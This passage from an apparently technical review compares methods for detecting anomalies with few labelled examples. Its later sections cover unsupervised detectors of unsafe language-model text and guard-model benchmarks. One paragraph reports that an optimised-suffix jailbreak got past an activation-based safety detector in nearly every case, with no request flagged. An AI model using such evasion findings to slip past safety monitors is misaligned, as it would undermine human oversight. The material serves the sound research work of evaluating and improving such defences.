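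Liznerski and colleagues then reduced the outliers to a single image. The best image gave hypersphere classification an AUROC of 0.777 on CIFAR-10 and 0.793 on ten ImageNet categories. It helped about as much as 32 random images. However, they found the best images by searching for the highest AUROC on the test set, which an operator with one outlier could not do. For each category, the search evaluated 64 candidate images in each of 50 rounds and trained a new network for every evaluation. The same kind of search for the worst image gave hypersphere classification 0.433 on CIFAR-10 and the classifier 0.263 on ImageNet, both below chance.

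In their last experiment, Liznerski and colleagues used no outliers and no normal training images. They used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, to compare how well each picture matched a phrase naming the normal category, such as "a photo of a ship", with how well it matched "a photo of something". This gave an AUROC of 0.985 on CIFAR-10 and 0.999 on ImageNet-30, but only 0.590 on handwritten digits. The method is zero-shot in the sense that nobody labelled anything for this task, but it requires a name for the normal category, and CLIP's training data presumably included many pictures of both the normal objects and the anomalies.

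So few outliers were enough mainly because the task was easy. The normal images all showed one kind of object, and the anomalies were ordinary photographs of other objects, much like the training outliers. Coarse features such as colour separated normal images from anomalies fairly well. When Liznerski and colleagues blurred every CIFAR-10 image, the best single outlier gave hypersphere classification almost the same AUROC as before, 0.775. Removing the coarse features and keeping the fine detail lowered it to 0.688.

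Their other tests support this explanation. When the normal data combined all categories but one, both methods needed more outliers. Random photographs did little to help find defects in manufactured goods, where a normal screw and a damaged one look nearly alike. Even with the entire outlier collection, hypersphere classification had an AUROC of about 0.70 on that task, compared with about 0.99 for a specialised detector.

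The contrast with Deep SAD's experiments, in which a classifier needed more than a thousand anomalies to become competitive, is still puzzling. The variety of the outliers cannot fully explain it, because Liznerski and colleagues found that a classifier trained on outliers from a single category, for example to tell cars from beavers, detected other anomalies quite well. Their training procedure may matter more, since they filled half of every batch with outliers and varied the images by cropping, flipping and changing colours. Without such balancing, a batch of 200 images contains about two anomalies when the labelled share is 1%. A weak supervised result with few labelled anomalies may therefore partly reflect how the researchers trained the classifier.

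### ADBench

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) covers a much wider range of data. It compares 14 unsupervised, seven semi-supervised and nine fully supervised algorithms on 57 datasets. Most of the datasets are tables of numerical features from fields such as medicine, finance and network security. Ten come from images and text, which pretrained networks converted into lists of numbers.

Han and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for testing, with the same proportion of anomalies in both. They revealed the labels of between 1% and 100% of the training anomalies, and left the remaining anomalies and all the normal examples unlabelled. They ran all the algorithms with default settings.

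With 1% of the anomalies labelled, the semi-supervised methods had a median AUROC of 0.756 and the supervised ones 0.608. At 5%, the medians were 0.810 and 0.727. Most semi-supervised methods needed only 1% to beat the best unsupervised method, a clustering-based detector, whereas most supervised methods needed 10%. With a large share labelled, the two groups performed about equally well.

In ADBench, one percent is a share of the anomalies, whereas in the Deep SAD experiments it is a share of the whole training set. ADBench also cuts datasets with more than 10,000 rows down to that size. The following counts are calculated from the published dataset sizes and rounded to whole numbers. They assume that cutting a dataset keeps its proportion of anomalies.

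| Dataset | Anomalies in training | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBase (e-mail) | 1,175 | 12 | 59 | 118 |
| Census, cut to 10,000 rows | 434 | 4 | 22 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10, one category normal | 184 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Thyroid (disease) | 65 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

So on CIFAR-10, 1% is about two images in ADBench and 51 in Ruff and colleagues' experiment. Without the cut, 1% of the census anomalies would have been 130 examples. Frauds are so rare in the fraud dataset that the training part of a 10,000-row sample has only about 12, and 1% of those is less than one.

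Such small counts make the 1% result more impressive, but two features of the comparison weaken the conclusion that a few labels improve an unsupervised detector. First, the semi-supervised methods are different algorithms from the clustering detector, so some of their advantage may not come from the labels. Second, the unsupervised detectors used default settings, which may have reduced their performance. Soenen and colleagues had recommended tuning such detectors on a small labelled set, but Han and colleagues mention this option only for the semi-supervised and supervised methods, and did not tune those either.

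The supervised median also understates how well supervised learning can do. At 1%, ensemble methods such as XGBoost and CatBoost, which combine many decision trees, had a median AUROC of 0.765, slightly above the semi-supervised median. Someone choosing between the two approaches would compare a calibrated detector with one of these ensembles rather than with the median classifier. XGBOD, one of the semi-supervised algorithms, runs several unsupervised detectors, adds their scores to the original features, and trains XGBoost on the result, so the labels determine how much the model relies on each score.

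In another experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the real anomalies in 47 datasets with artificial ones of a known type. For three of the four types, most methods that used labels did worse than the best unsupervised detector. The local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, was best at finding "local" anomalies, which lie just outside the normal clusters. XGBOD beat it only when more than half of the anomalies were labelled, and no other method that used labels beat it at all. The methods that used labels did better than the unsupervised ones on the fourth type, anomalies that form their own clusters. Han and colleagues' explanation is that a few examples can represent a cluster but not scattered points with little in common.

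This result supports unsupervised detection less strongly than it seems to, because no single unsupervised detector was best for every type of anomaly. The local outlier factor, for example, did poorly on clustered anomalies. An operator therefore has to know which type to expect, and labels are one way to find out.

### Substitutes for real outliers

If labelled anomalies are hard to obtain, a language model can write some. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, to write outliers for a text classifier. For outliers in a related domain, they included examples of the normal data in the prompt. For distant ones, such as mathematics problems, the model first wrote a few examples, then used them to guide the rest. They trained a smaller model, Llama-2 13B, on about 6,000 texts, roughly a third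 of them outliers. For comparison, they trained another model on a similar number of real outliers.

The table gives the percentage of outliers caught at a 5% FPR. The normal data came from either Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, or the non-violent unethical behaviour section of BeaverTails, a set of prompts and responses. The third column gives the best of four scores computed from a model that had not been trained on any outliers.

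| Normal data | Outliers | No outliers in training | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Mathematics problems | 3.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Civil Comments | Film-review sentences | 38.1 | 89.8 | 99.9 |
| Civil Comments | Machine-written hate speech | 16.2 | 87.3 | 95.2 |
| BeaverTails | Mathematics problems | 75.5 | 100 | 99.8 |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 10.3 | 44.2 | 78.0 |
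| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 8.3 | 33.6 | 49.4 |

Synthetic outliers worked as well as real ones for mathematics, which is easy to tell apart from online comments. They were clearly worse for categories of harm that resemble the normal data, though still far better than using no outliers. The last two rows are the closest to the problem of detecting a new kind of harmful text, and in those rows many outliers went undetected even after training on real outliers from the right categories.

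Abbas and colleagues generated synthetic data for each kind of outlier in the test, so the designer had to know which kinds to generate. When they used only synthetic hate speech as training outliers, the detector's miss rate on mathematics problems was 41 percentage points higher than that of a detector trained on real hate speech. Adding synthetic mathematics problems almost closed that gap, and the detector then also caught every programming problem, though it had not trained on any.

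Deployment itself can also supply outliers. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, in *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, presented in 2025 at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI, start with an unsupervised detector and retrain it repeatedly on the unlabelled images it meets in use. At each step, the current detector assigns the labels itself, treating as an outlier any image that scores above 95% of the training data. The new score is

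s(x) = σ_in(x) − λ σ_out(x)

where σ_in measures how far x is from the normal images and σ_out how far it is from the presumed outliers. The weight λ is small while the outliers are too few to describe reliably. As more accumulate, the method gradually shifts from this score to an ordinary binary classifier, which takes over completely at 300 presumed outliers.

In a test on chest X-rays, the detector received ten batches of 50 images, a fifth of which showed disease. Its AUROC, averaged over time, was 0.909, compared with 0.853 for a fixed Mahalanobis detector. The same comparison showed a rise from 0.781 to 0.831 on retinal photographs, but only from 0.908 to 0.918 on X-rays of fingers. A plain classifier and hypersphere classification, which had both learned a lot from random photographs, did worse on average than the fixed detector when trained on the same self-labelled images. One weakness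 of self-labelling is that the detector learns only from outliers it already flags, and any normal images it flags by mistake go into training as outliers.

Doorenbos and colleagues also measured what a few correct labels add. On CIFAR-10 with one normal category, their unsupervised detector's AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.918 with five true outliers and 0.927 with ten. The detector used a network pretrained on ImageNet, which probably explains why it did better with no outliers than Deep SAD did with 1,250. How the labels were used also mattered. An existing method that subtracts one Mahalanobis distance from another without scaling for confidence reached only 0.847 with five outliers, below the 0.860 of the Mahalanobis detector with none.

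They expect such small samples to help because a hospital's setting determines which kinds of outliers turn up, so past outliers resemble future ones. Most of the gains from a few labels depend on a similar assumption, which an attacker can break. ADBench draws the labelled and test anomalies at random from the same dataset, and even the photographs in Deep SAD's eight unfamiliar categories come from the same collection as those in the labelled category.

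## When known anomalies make unknown ones harder to find

Training on labelled anomalies of one type can make a detector worse at finding other types than it was without labels. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, showed this by comparing pairs of detectors, one trained only on normal data and the other also trained on a single labelled type of anomaly. They tested both on each of the remaining types separately. The Deep SAD experiments had averaged results over types, which can hide worse performance on some of them.

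### Relative scoring bias

Ye and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give the same FPR, then subtract one TPR from the other. They call the difference the relative scoring bias:

ξ(s, s′) = TPR(s′, τ′) − TPR(s, τ)

Here s and τ are the score and threshold of the detector trained only on normal data, and s′ and τ′ are those of the detector that also used labels. The value is positive if the labels helped detect the test anomalies and negative if they hurt.

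They also proved how many validation examples are enough to estimate ξ to within an error ε. The number grows roughly as 1/(α²ε²), where α is the share of anomalies among the examples, so halving the permitted error takes about four times as many. The bound is very conservative. With 10% anomalies, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, its first term alone is about 1.3 million examples, whereas by the usual standard-error formula a few hundred anomalies should be enough. A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the validation anomalies are a random sample of those the detector will face, so it can't help an operator discover a bias against a type of anomaly that nobody has labelled.

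### Better at pullovers, worse at boots

In the main experiment, Ye and colleagues trained Deep SVDD on 6,000 normal pictures, all of tops from Fashion-MNIST, and Deep SAD on the same pictures plus 600 labelled pictures of another kind of clothing. They set the thresholds using 1,000 more pictures of tops. The table gives the TPR at a 5% FPR, averaged over 100 runs. In the last column, shirts and sneakers had equal weight in training.

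| Test pictures | No labels | Shirts labelled | Sneakers labelled | Both labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Pullovers | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Coats | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Dresses | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Bags | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Trousers | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Boots | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Sandals | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
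| Sneakers | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shirt labels raised the TPR on pullovers from 0.13 to 0.90 but lowered it on boots from 0.92 to 0.29. Averaged over the eight types without labels, the TPR rose from 0.38 to 0.40, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that the labels were harmless.

The same thing happened with attacks on mobile radio networks. After training on one narrowband attack, Deep SAD detected another narrowband attack 93% of the time, where Deep SVDD had almost always missed it. But the TPR on a wideband attack sent past an obstacle fell from 0.99 to 0.38. The size of the loss also depends on the detector. When trained with shirt labels, autoencoders, which score an input by how badly they reconstruct it, lost much less on boots (0.98 to 0.90) but even more on trousers (0.59 to 0.07).

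Ye and colleagues attribute the losses to labelled anomalies that closely resemble the normal data. Shirts look like tops, so learning to separate them changes the scores greatly. Labelling sneakers, which look nothing like tops, improved detection of other footwear and bags with hardly any losses. This is only a tendency, since sneaker labels reduced a related detector's TPR on trousers from 0.32 to 0.11, though the result varied widely between runs. Similarity to the labelled type also doesn't reliably predict which types will gain. Dresses and bags are equally far from shirts by the pixel distance that Ye and colleagues used, yet the shirt labels improved detection of dresses and worsened detection of bags.

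More varied labels prevented some of the losses. Giving sneakers 10% of the weight and shirts the other 90% restored the TPR on boots to 0.87. The TPR on trousers stayed at 0.10 or below in all three mixtures.

### How labels on one side move the boundary

The earlier two-number example shows how this can happen if we make the numbers, x and y, uncorrelated. The unsupervised score is then the distance from the origin, and the threshold of 2.45 still gives an FPR of 5%. One type of anomaly clusters around (3, 0) and another around (−3, 0), both with the same spread as the normal data. The detector catches 77% of each type.

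Now suppose that an operator has labels only for the anomalies around (3, 0) and trains a classifier to tell them from the normal data. The best possible classifier ranks inputs by the density of the labelled anomalies divided by the density of the normal data:

p₁(x, y) / p₀(x, y) = exp(3x − 4.5)

This ratio rises with x and does not depend on y, so the boundary changes from a circle around the normal data to a vertical line. Placing the line at x = 1.645 gives an FPR of 5%. The classifier then catches 91% of the labelled type but practically none of the anomalies around (−3, 0), because it scores them lower than almost all the normal data.

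Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, illustrate the same problem using blood pressure. A classifier trained on healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure will treat very low blood pressure as normal. To fix this, they add synthetic anomalies, spread evenly over the whole range of possible inputs, to the labelled ones. The anomaly density then never falls to zero, so the ratio is high wherever normal data are rare. In the example above, if half of the anomaly class consists of points spread evenly over the square from −6 to 6, the classifier again flags (−3, 0) at an FPR of 5%.

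They tested this on network traffic, with one type of attack labelled in training. On denial-of-service attacks, which were not in the training data, an ordinary classifier had an average precision of 0.345, worse than the 0.431 expected from random ranking. Adding as many synthetic anomalies as there were real training examples raised the classifier's average precision to 0.793. Across five datasets, they improved results on 19 of 24 unseen anomaly types. Deep SAD scored 0.899 on the denial-of-service attacks without the synthetic anomalies and 0.842 with them. It probably needed them less because its training already gathers the normal data into a compact region, though the clothing experiment shows that this protection can fail.

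Another remedy is to keep the old score alongside the new one. In the example, an operator could flag any input with a distance above 2.72 or an x above 1.96. Each rule has an FPR of 2.5%, so together they flag at most 5% of normal inputs. They catch at least 85% of the labelled type and 68% of the anomalies around (−3, 0). The operator loses a little performance on both types but avoids missing one almost entirely.

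### When labels carry over to unknown types

*Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2023) shows that labelled anomalies can help detect unknown ones that look different, if both lead to the same best boundary at the chosen FPR. In the example, anomalies around (6, 0) are as far from the labelled cluster around (3, 0) as the normal data are. But the density ratio to the normal data rises with x for both groups of anomalies, so the classifier trained on the labelled group is also the best possible one for the other. A change in the anomalies' spread can change the best boundary even if their centre stays the same.

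Kalan and Kpotufe also show that known and unknown anomalies can require very different numbers of labels even when the best boundary is the same for both. If known anomalies rarely fall near the boundary, it takes more of them to locate it, an effect they measure with an exponent ρ. Ignoring constants, n labels of the known type can be only as useful as n^(1/ρ) labels of the unknown type. With ρ = 2, for example, it can take 10,000 known anomalies to match 100 unknown ones. In regions where known anomalies never occur, their labels don't show where to draw the boundary. Kalan and Kpotufe deal with this by considering only detectors that flag everything outside the region where normal data occur, which is the assumption behind unsupervised detection.

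Labels on obvious anomalies are unlikely to help with subtle ones. For example, the TPR on pullovers was only 0.13 with the sneaker labels. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in tables of numerical features in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*. They labelled anomalies far from the normal data, then gradually replaced the test anomalies with unlabelled types closer to it. Three specialised detectors, including DevNet, which learns to score labelled anomalies far above normal examples, did best when all the test anomalies were of labelled types. As the share of unlabelled types grew, these detectors fell behind general-purpose classifiers built from decision trees and behind models pretrained on many tables.

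Subtle anomalies may be just as hard to find without labels, so this decline alone does not show that labels did harm. But in a test on metal nuts, DevNet scored unseen defects near zero even when they lay close to the known ones. Its high-scoring regions fit tightly around the labelled types.

### Open-set supervised anomaly detection

In 2022, Ding, Pang and Shen formulated a task that requires a detector to use a few labelled anomalies without losing the ability to find other types. They called it open-set supervised anomaly detection. Their method, DRA, which Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, describe, has four components that share one image network:

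- One learns to recognise the labelled anomalies.
- Another learns from pseudo-anomalies, made by pasting altered patches into normal images or taken from an unrelated image collection.
- A third subtracts the average features of five normal images from those of the input and looks for unusual differences.
- The last learns what normal images look like as a whole.

The anomaly score is the sum of the first three outputs minus the fourth. An unfamiliar defect can therefore score highly even if it looks nothing like the labelled ones.

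To test this, Ding and colleagues trained on one or ten examples of a single anomaly type and removed that type from the test. They compared DRA with DevNet and with KDAD, an unsupervised detector. In *Distribution Prototype Diffusion Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a later method, DPDL, on the same six collections. DPDL represents normal images by a set of Gaussian distributions and pushes the known anomalies away from them. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC on unseen types with one labelled example and then with ten, averaged over the choice of labelled type.

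| Images | KDAD (no labels) | DevNet | DRA | DPDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.779 | 0.767 / 0.847 | 0.901 / 0.935 | 0.941 / 0.956 |
| Metal nuts | 0.734 | 0.855 / 0.965 | 0.932 / 0.945 | 0.944 / 0.978 |
| Fabric | 0.580 | 0.646 / 0.683 | 0.684 / 0.733 | 0.753 / 0.798 |
| Solar cells | 0.737 | 0.648 / 0.702 | 0.703 / 0.766 | 0.762 / 0.818 |
| Mars rover photographs | 0.644 | 0.511 / 0.588 | 0.667 / 0.695 | 0.733 / 0.778 |
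| Endoscopy | 0.403 | 0.595 / 0.822 | 0.700 / 0.844 | 0.715 / 0.864 |

With ten labelled examples, DRA did better than KDAD on all six collections, and with one it did worse only on solar cells. DevNet did worse than KDAD on three collections with one example and on two with ten. These results support a weaker claim than Ding and colleagues' statement that earlier supervised methods did worse on most of the datasets. KDAD is also a rather easy baseline to beat, since its AUROC on endoscopy images is below chance. It uses a different network too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels the way Ye and colleagues' pairs do. Averaging results over all the unseen types can also hide a large drop in performance on one of them.

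Pseudo-anomalies must be realistic enough for the detector to learn from them. *IMPACT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple alterations of this kind work poorly for time series because they break the order of events and produce trivial or unrealistic anomalies. Its method estimates how much each training example influences the model and uses those estimates to generate more realistic pseudo-anomalies.

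Progress on this task may also come partly from how researchers choose which version of a model to report. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, retrained three open-set detectors for graphs, such as networks of accounts or products. They used 50 labelled anomalies of one type for training and 30 more of the same type for validation. Researchers in this field typically report the training epoch with the best test score, which requires labels for the unseen types. When the study chose the epoch by validation score instead, the AUROC of its own detector fell by 0.045 to 0.080 on three graphs whose "anomalies" were relabelled minority classes. The drop was at most 0.014 on three graphs with real fraud, but those have only one labelled type of anomaly, so they cannot be used to test detection of unseen types. The leading method changed on two of the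 seven graphs where all three detectors could run. The study did not include DRA or DPDL, whose AUROCs in the table differ by 0.012 to 0.083.

### Ranking harm and threshold harm

The losses described so far are cases of ranking harm, in which retraining leaves some anomalies scoring below normal inputs that they previously outscored. Moving the threshold is a poor remedy. In the two-dimensional example, catching even half of the anomalies around (−3, 0) would require flagging every input with x above −3, which includes 99.9% of the normal data.

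Using labels only to set a threshold avoids this, because the detector's scores stay the same. But the operator can still misjudge how many anomalies the detector misses, a problem called threshold harm. Deep SVDD, trained without labels and set to a 5% false positive rate, caught 92% of boots and 9% of shirts. An operator with only boots as labelled examples would estimate that the detector misses 8% of anomalies, when it missed 91% of shirts.

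A misleading estimate can also lead to a bad choice of threshold. Suppose the operator in the two-dimensional example keeps the distance score and has labelled anomalies only around (5, 0). Raising the threshold from 2.45 to 3.5 cuts the FPR from 5% to 0.2%, and the detector still catches 95% of these anomalies. But it catches only 37% of the anomalies around (−3, 0), down from 77%. Lowering the threshold again would restore the earlier performance, but an operator judging by the labelled examples would have no reason to do so.

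A retrained detector also needs a threshold, so both kinds of harm can affect it. Tests on held-out anomaly types can reveal both if the results are reported separately for each type.

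## Detectors fitted only to safe text: how far they get before any calibration

Labels for one kind of anomaly can make a detector worse at finding another, which is a reason to test how well a detector of unsafe text works without any labels. Two groups built such detectors in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. Chen and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, found that theirs fell short of a supervised classifier. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues reported in *Trust The Typical* (ICLR 2026) that theirs made far fewer errors than supervised safety classifiers already in use.

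### Sparse autoencoders and FreqMask-KM

Chen and colleagues' simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, uses a language model's activations at the end of the model's response. In LLaMA3-8B, these are 4,096 numbers at a single layer. The raw list is hard to interpret because each number helps to represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that converts the list into a longer one in which most entries are zero. These entries are called features, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

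The SAE turns the activations a into features z, then tries to recover the activations from them:

z = ReLU(W_E a + b_E)  and  â = W_D z + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses the weights W and b to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

Chen and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each language model, using only safe data. The first term of the training loss penalises lost information, and the second pushes feature activations towards zero. For LLaMA3-8B, the SAE has 16,384 features, and an input activates about 66 of them on average.

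FreqMask-KM then takes three steps:

- It sorts the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters with the k-means algorithm, which alternates between assigning each example to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its examples.
- It keeps only the k features that safe examples activate most often, with k between 25 and 400. This selection is the mask, and it is the same for every cluster.
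- It assigns a new response to the nearest centre μ and adds up the differences from that centre over the features in the mask M:

s(x) = Σ_{j∈M} |zⱼ(x) − μⱼ|

Suppose there are five features and two clusters, with centres at (3, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4, 2, 0). The mask keeps the first four features, because safe inputs rarely activate the fifth. A response with features (6, 1, 0, 0, 2) is closest to the first centre and scores |6 − 3| = 3, with nothing added for its unusual fifth feature.

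Masking rare features can help an anomaly detector because thousands of weak, irregular features can together produce more random variation than the few informative ones can overcome. Chen and colleagues construct a mathematical example in which the masked score ranks inputs perfectly, while the AUROC of the unmasked score approaches 0.5 as the number of rare features grows. Among their six language models, the mask raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss-20B and from 0.766 to 0.856 on Gemma-4-26B, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four.

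Within a cluster, safe and unsafe responses activated almost the same masked features and differed mainly in how strongly they activated them. This comparison covers only features in the mask, so it doesn't show whether unsafe responses also activate rare features.

A second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate mask for each cluster, which selects a small set of features from which the SAE can still reconstruct that cluster's activations. It then fits a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the SAE to the cluster. The score is the reconstruction error, on the assumption that an SAE adapted to safe responses will reconstruct unsafe ones badly.

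### The gap to a supervised probe

For each language model, Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 safe examples and 314,000 unsafe ones. They fitted the detectors to 80% of the safe examples and tested on the rest. The unsafe examples came from the benchmarks BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (hateful language) and HarmBench (attacks produced by eight methods).

The supervised comparison was a linear probe trained on SAE features with safe and unsafe labels. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC and then the TPR at a 5% FPR, averaged over the three benchmarks. The Gaussian mixture is an older method that models the safe data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Here it used raw activations instead of SAE features.

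| Language model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Gaussian mixture | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.762 / 0.287 | 0.794 / 0.359 | 0.780 / 0.343 | 0.982 / 0.876 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.914 / 0.675 | 0.896 / 0.685 | 0.881 / 0.664 | 0.993 / 0.964 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.937 / 0.457 | 0.912 / 0.450 | 0.906 / 0.381 | 0.972 / 0.905 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.915 / 0.429 | 0.917 / 0.581 | 0.942 / 0.639 | 0.993 / 0.957 |
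| GPT-oss-20B | 0.900 / 0.535 | 0.919 / 0.719 | 0.925 / 0.725 | 0.990 / 0.948 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.856 / 0.264 | 0.904 / 0.642 | 0.861 / 0.624 | 0.983 / 0.942 |

On the five larger models, the best unsupervised detector had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.08 below the probe's. Chen and colleagues present this gap as acceptable because the detector doesn't require knowing the unsafe data in advance. The gap looks much larger at a fixed FPR. On LLaMA3-8B, where the AUROC gap is smallest, FreqMask-KM misses 54% of unsafe responses at a 5% FPR, while the probe misses under 10%.

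The size of the TPR gap depends partly on the choice of probe. A linear probe trained on LLaMA3-8B's raw activations instead of its SAE features had the same AUROC, 0.972, but a TPR of only 0.748. Both probes learned from labelled examples of the same three categories that appeared in the test.

On the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, the unsupervised detectors scored poorly, but the probe reached an AUROC of 0.982, so the model's activations do distinguish safe from unsafe responses. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak unsupervised scores to the quality of the model's representations. A likelier explanation is that safe responses also vary a good deal along the direction that separates them from unsafe ones, so a detector fitted only to safe data does not flag the difference as unusual.

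The new detectors hardly improved on simpler ones. Averaged over the five larger models, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.904 and LearnedMask-LoRA 0.909, compared with 0.903 for the Gaussian mixture and 0.893 for the plain Mahalanobis distance. Chen and colleagues argue that any successful method must exploit, explicitly or implicitly, the fact that similar inputs share a small set of active features. That is hard to refute, because they can count any simpler method's success as implicit use. Their variant of FreqMask-KM that follows the idea more closely, using a separate frequency mask for each cluster, averaged only 0.790.

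FreqMask-KM also failed against a jailbreak that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 requests to LLaMA3-8B and 47 of 50 to Qwen2-1.5B, and the detector flagged none of them. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only to detect new attacks that are not adaptive. However, the attacker in this test had adapted only to the language model's refusals and had not tried to lower the anomaly score. The detector may therefore also miss other new attacks, including those by people who do not know that a detector exists.

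### Settings that depended on unsafe labels

Chen and colleagues chose their detectors' settings by AUROC and describe no separate validation set, so they apparently used the same unsafe data to choose the settings and to report results. The main search for FreqMask-KM covered only 15 combinations, made up of three cluster counts and five mask sizes. That is far fewer than the 210 searched for the image detector ODIN, but the choice of settings still mattered a great deal.

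With 100 clusters on Qwen3-8B, a mask of 50 features gave an AUROC of 0.378, well below chance, while a mask of 200 gave 0.915. On Gemma-4-26B the smaller mask did better, with 0.820 for 50 features and 0.549 for 200. The number of clusters could also matter. On Ministral-8B the AUROC was 0.914 with 50 clusters but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100.

An operator without unsafe examples would not know which settings to use. An uninformed choice would achieve an AUROC of roughly 0.75, based on averaging the published results for 100 clusters over the five mask sizes and the five larger models, compared with 0.904 for the selected settings. The Mahalanobis distance depended much less on labels, since the search selected the same regularisation constant for all six models. Its average AUROC of 0.893 is a better guide to what safe data alone can provide.

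LearnedMask-LoRA also depended on labels to decide whether to use its adapter. Chen and colleagues switched the adapter off for Qwen2-1.5B and GPT-oss-20B after finding that it lowered AUROC on those models. On GPT-oss-20B, leaving it on would have reduced AUROC from 0.919 to 0.818, and an operator with only safe data would have had no sign of the drop.

Chen and colleagues chose the layer without labels, using a rule of thumb that favours layers slightly past the middle. Against HarmBench attacks on Gemma-4-26B, FreqMask-KM reached 0.828 at the chosen layer but would have reached 0.963 at an earlier one. On LLaMA3-8B, the chosen layer, 25, gave 0.956, while layers 24 and 28 gave 0.799 and 0.785. Part of layer 25's advantage may come from the other settings, which had been selected for that layer and were kept fixed in this comparison.

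### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues' detector examines the text itself, so it does not need a language model's activations. Three text encoders each convert a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to those of texts with similar meanings. The detector compares the prompt's neighbourhood with those of safe reference texts, using four features from *Forte* (2024), a method for detecting unusual images.

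Each text has a ball around it that reaches as far as its k-th nearest neighbour. For a reference text, the neighbours are other reference texts. For a new text, they are the other texts in the batch that the detector is scoring. The four features are:

- Precision is 1 if the new text lies inside the ball of at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise.
- Density counts how many reference balls contain the new text, divided by a constant.
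- Recall is the share of reference texts inside the new text's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise.

Four features from each of three encoders give 12 numbers per text. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine learns which combinations of these numbers are normal for safe texts. Ganguly and colleagues chose the number of mixture components by a statistical criterion that, unlike the AUROC search for FreqMask-KM, needs no unsafe labels. They used about 40,000 safe texts for the main tests, though around 1,000 were enough for an AUROC near 0.9 on most benchmarks.

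They compared the detector with guard models, which are classifiers that developers train to filter harmful prompts and responses, and with commercial moderation services. The table shows eight of the benchmarks, using the support vector machine version of their detector. The first three contain offensive or hateful posts and comments, and the other five contain harmful requests or jailbreaks. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the published "FPR at 95% TPR", as a percentage.

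| Benchmark | Trust The Typical | DuoGuard | PolyGuard | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 / 2.0 | 0.827 / 75.2 | 0.783 / 53.2 | 0.921 / 51.7 |
| Davidson | 0.991 / 3.5 | 0.895 / 61.7 | 0.879 / 22.2 | 0.979 / 10.7 |
| Civil Comments | 0.968 / 17.2 | 0.879 / 67.4 | 0.790 / 54.5 | 0.971 / 14.1 |
| AdvBench | 0.958 / 17.3 | 0.824 / 93.3 | 0.867 / 66.5 | 0.790 / 95.6 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 / 58.5 | 0.801 / 95.5 | 0.860 / 64.5 | 0.725 / 95.0 |
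| BeaverTails | 0.608 / 87.6 | 0.853 / 80.6 | 0.807 / 72.7 | 0.792 / 84.3 |
| XSTest | 0.580 / 87.6 | 0.842 / 78.1 | 0.801 / 87.1 | 0.793 / 73.8 |
| WildGuardMix (test) | 0.888 / 36.6 | 0.737 / 84.5 | 0.784 / 76.9 | – |

The most striking result is the 2.0% on OffensEval, about 26 times lower than the Perspective API's rate. Ganguly and colleagues describe it as a 37-fold reduction from the best competitor, but they are comparing it with DuoGuard's 75.2%, which is higher than the Perspective API's rate. The Perspective API also did slightly better than Trust The Typical on Civil Comments. On four of the six benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks in the paper's main comparison, at least one guard model had a higher AUROC than the better version of Trust The Typical.

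Despite its name, the second number in each cell is probably the share of harmful prompts missed at a 5% FPR, a reversed version of the metric that is common in papers on images. Ganguly and colleagues define it as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but their figures fit the reversed version. In a test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, for example, the published rate is 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but not a whole number out of 250. On this reading, the detector catches 98% of the OffensEval posts at a 5% FPR, which is still an excellent result.

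### Why the guard models did so badly

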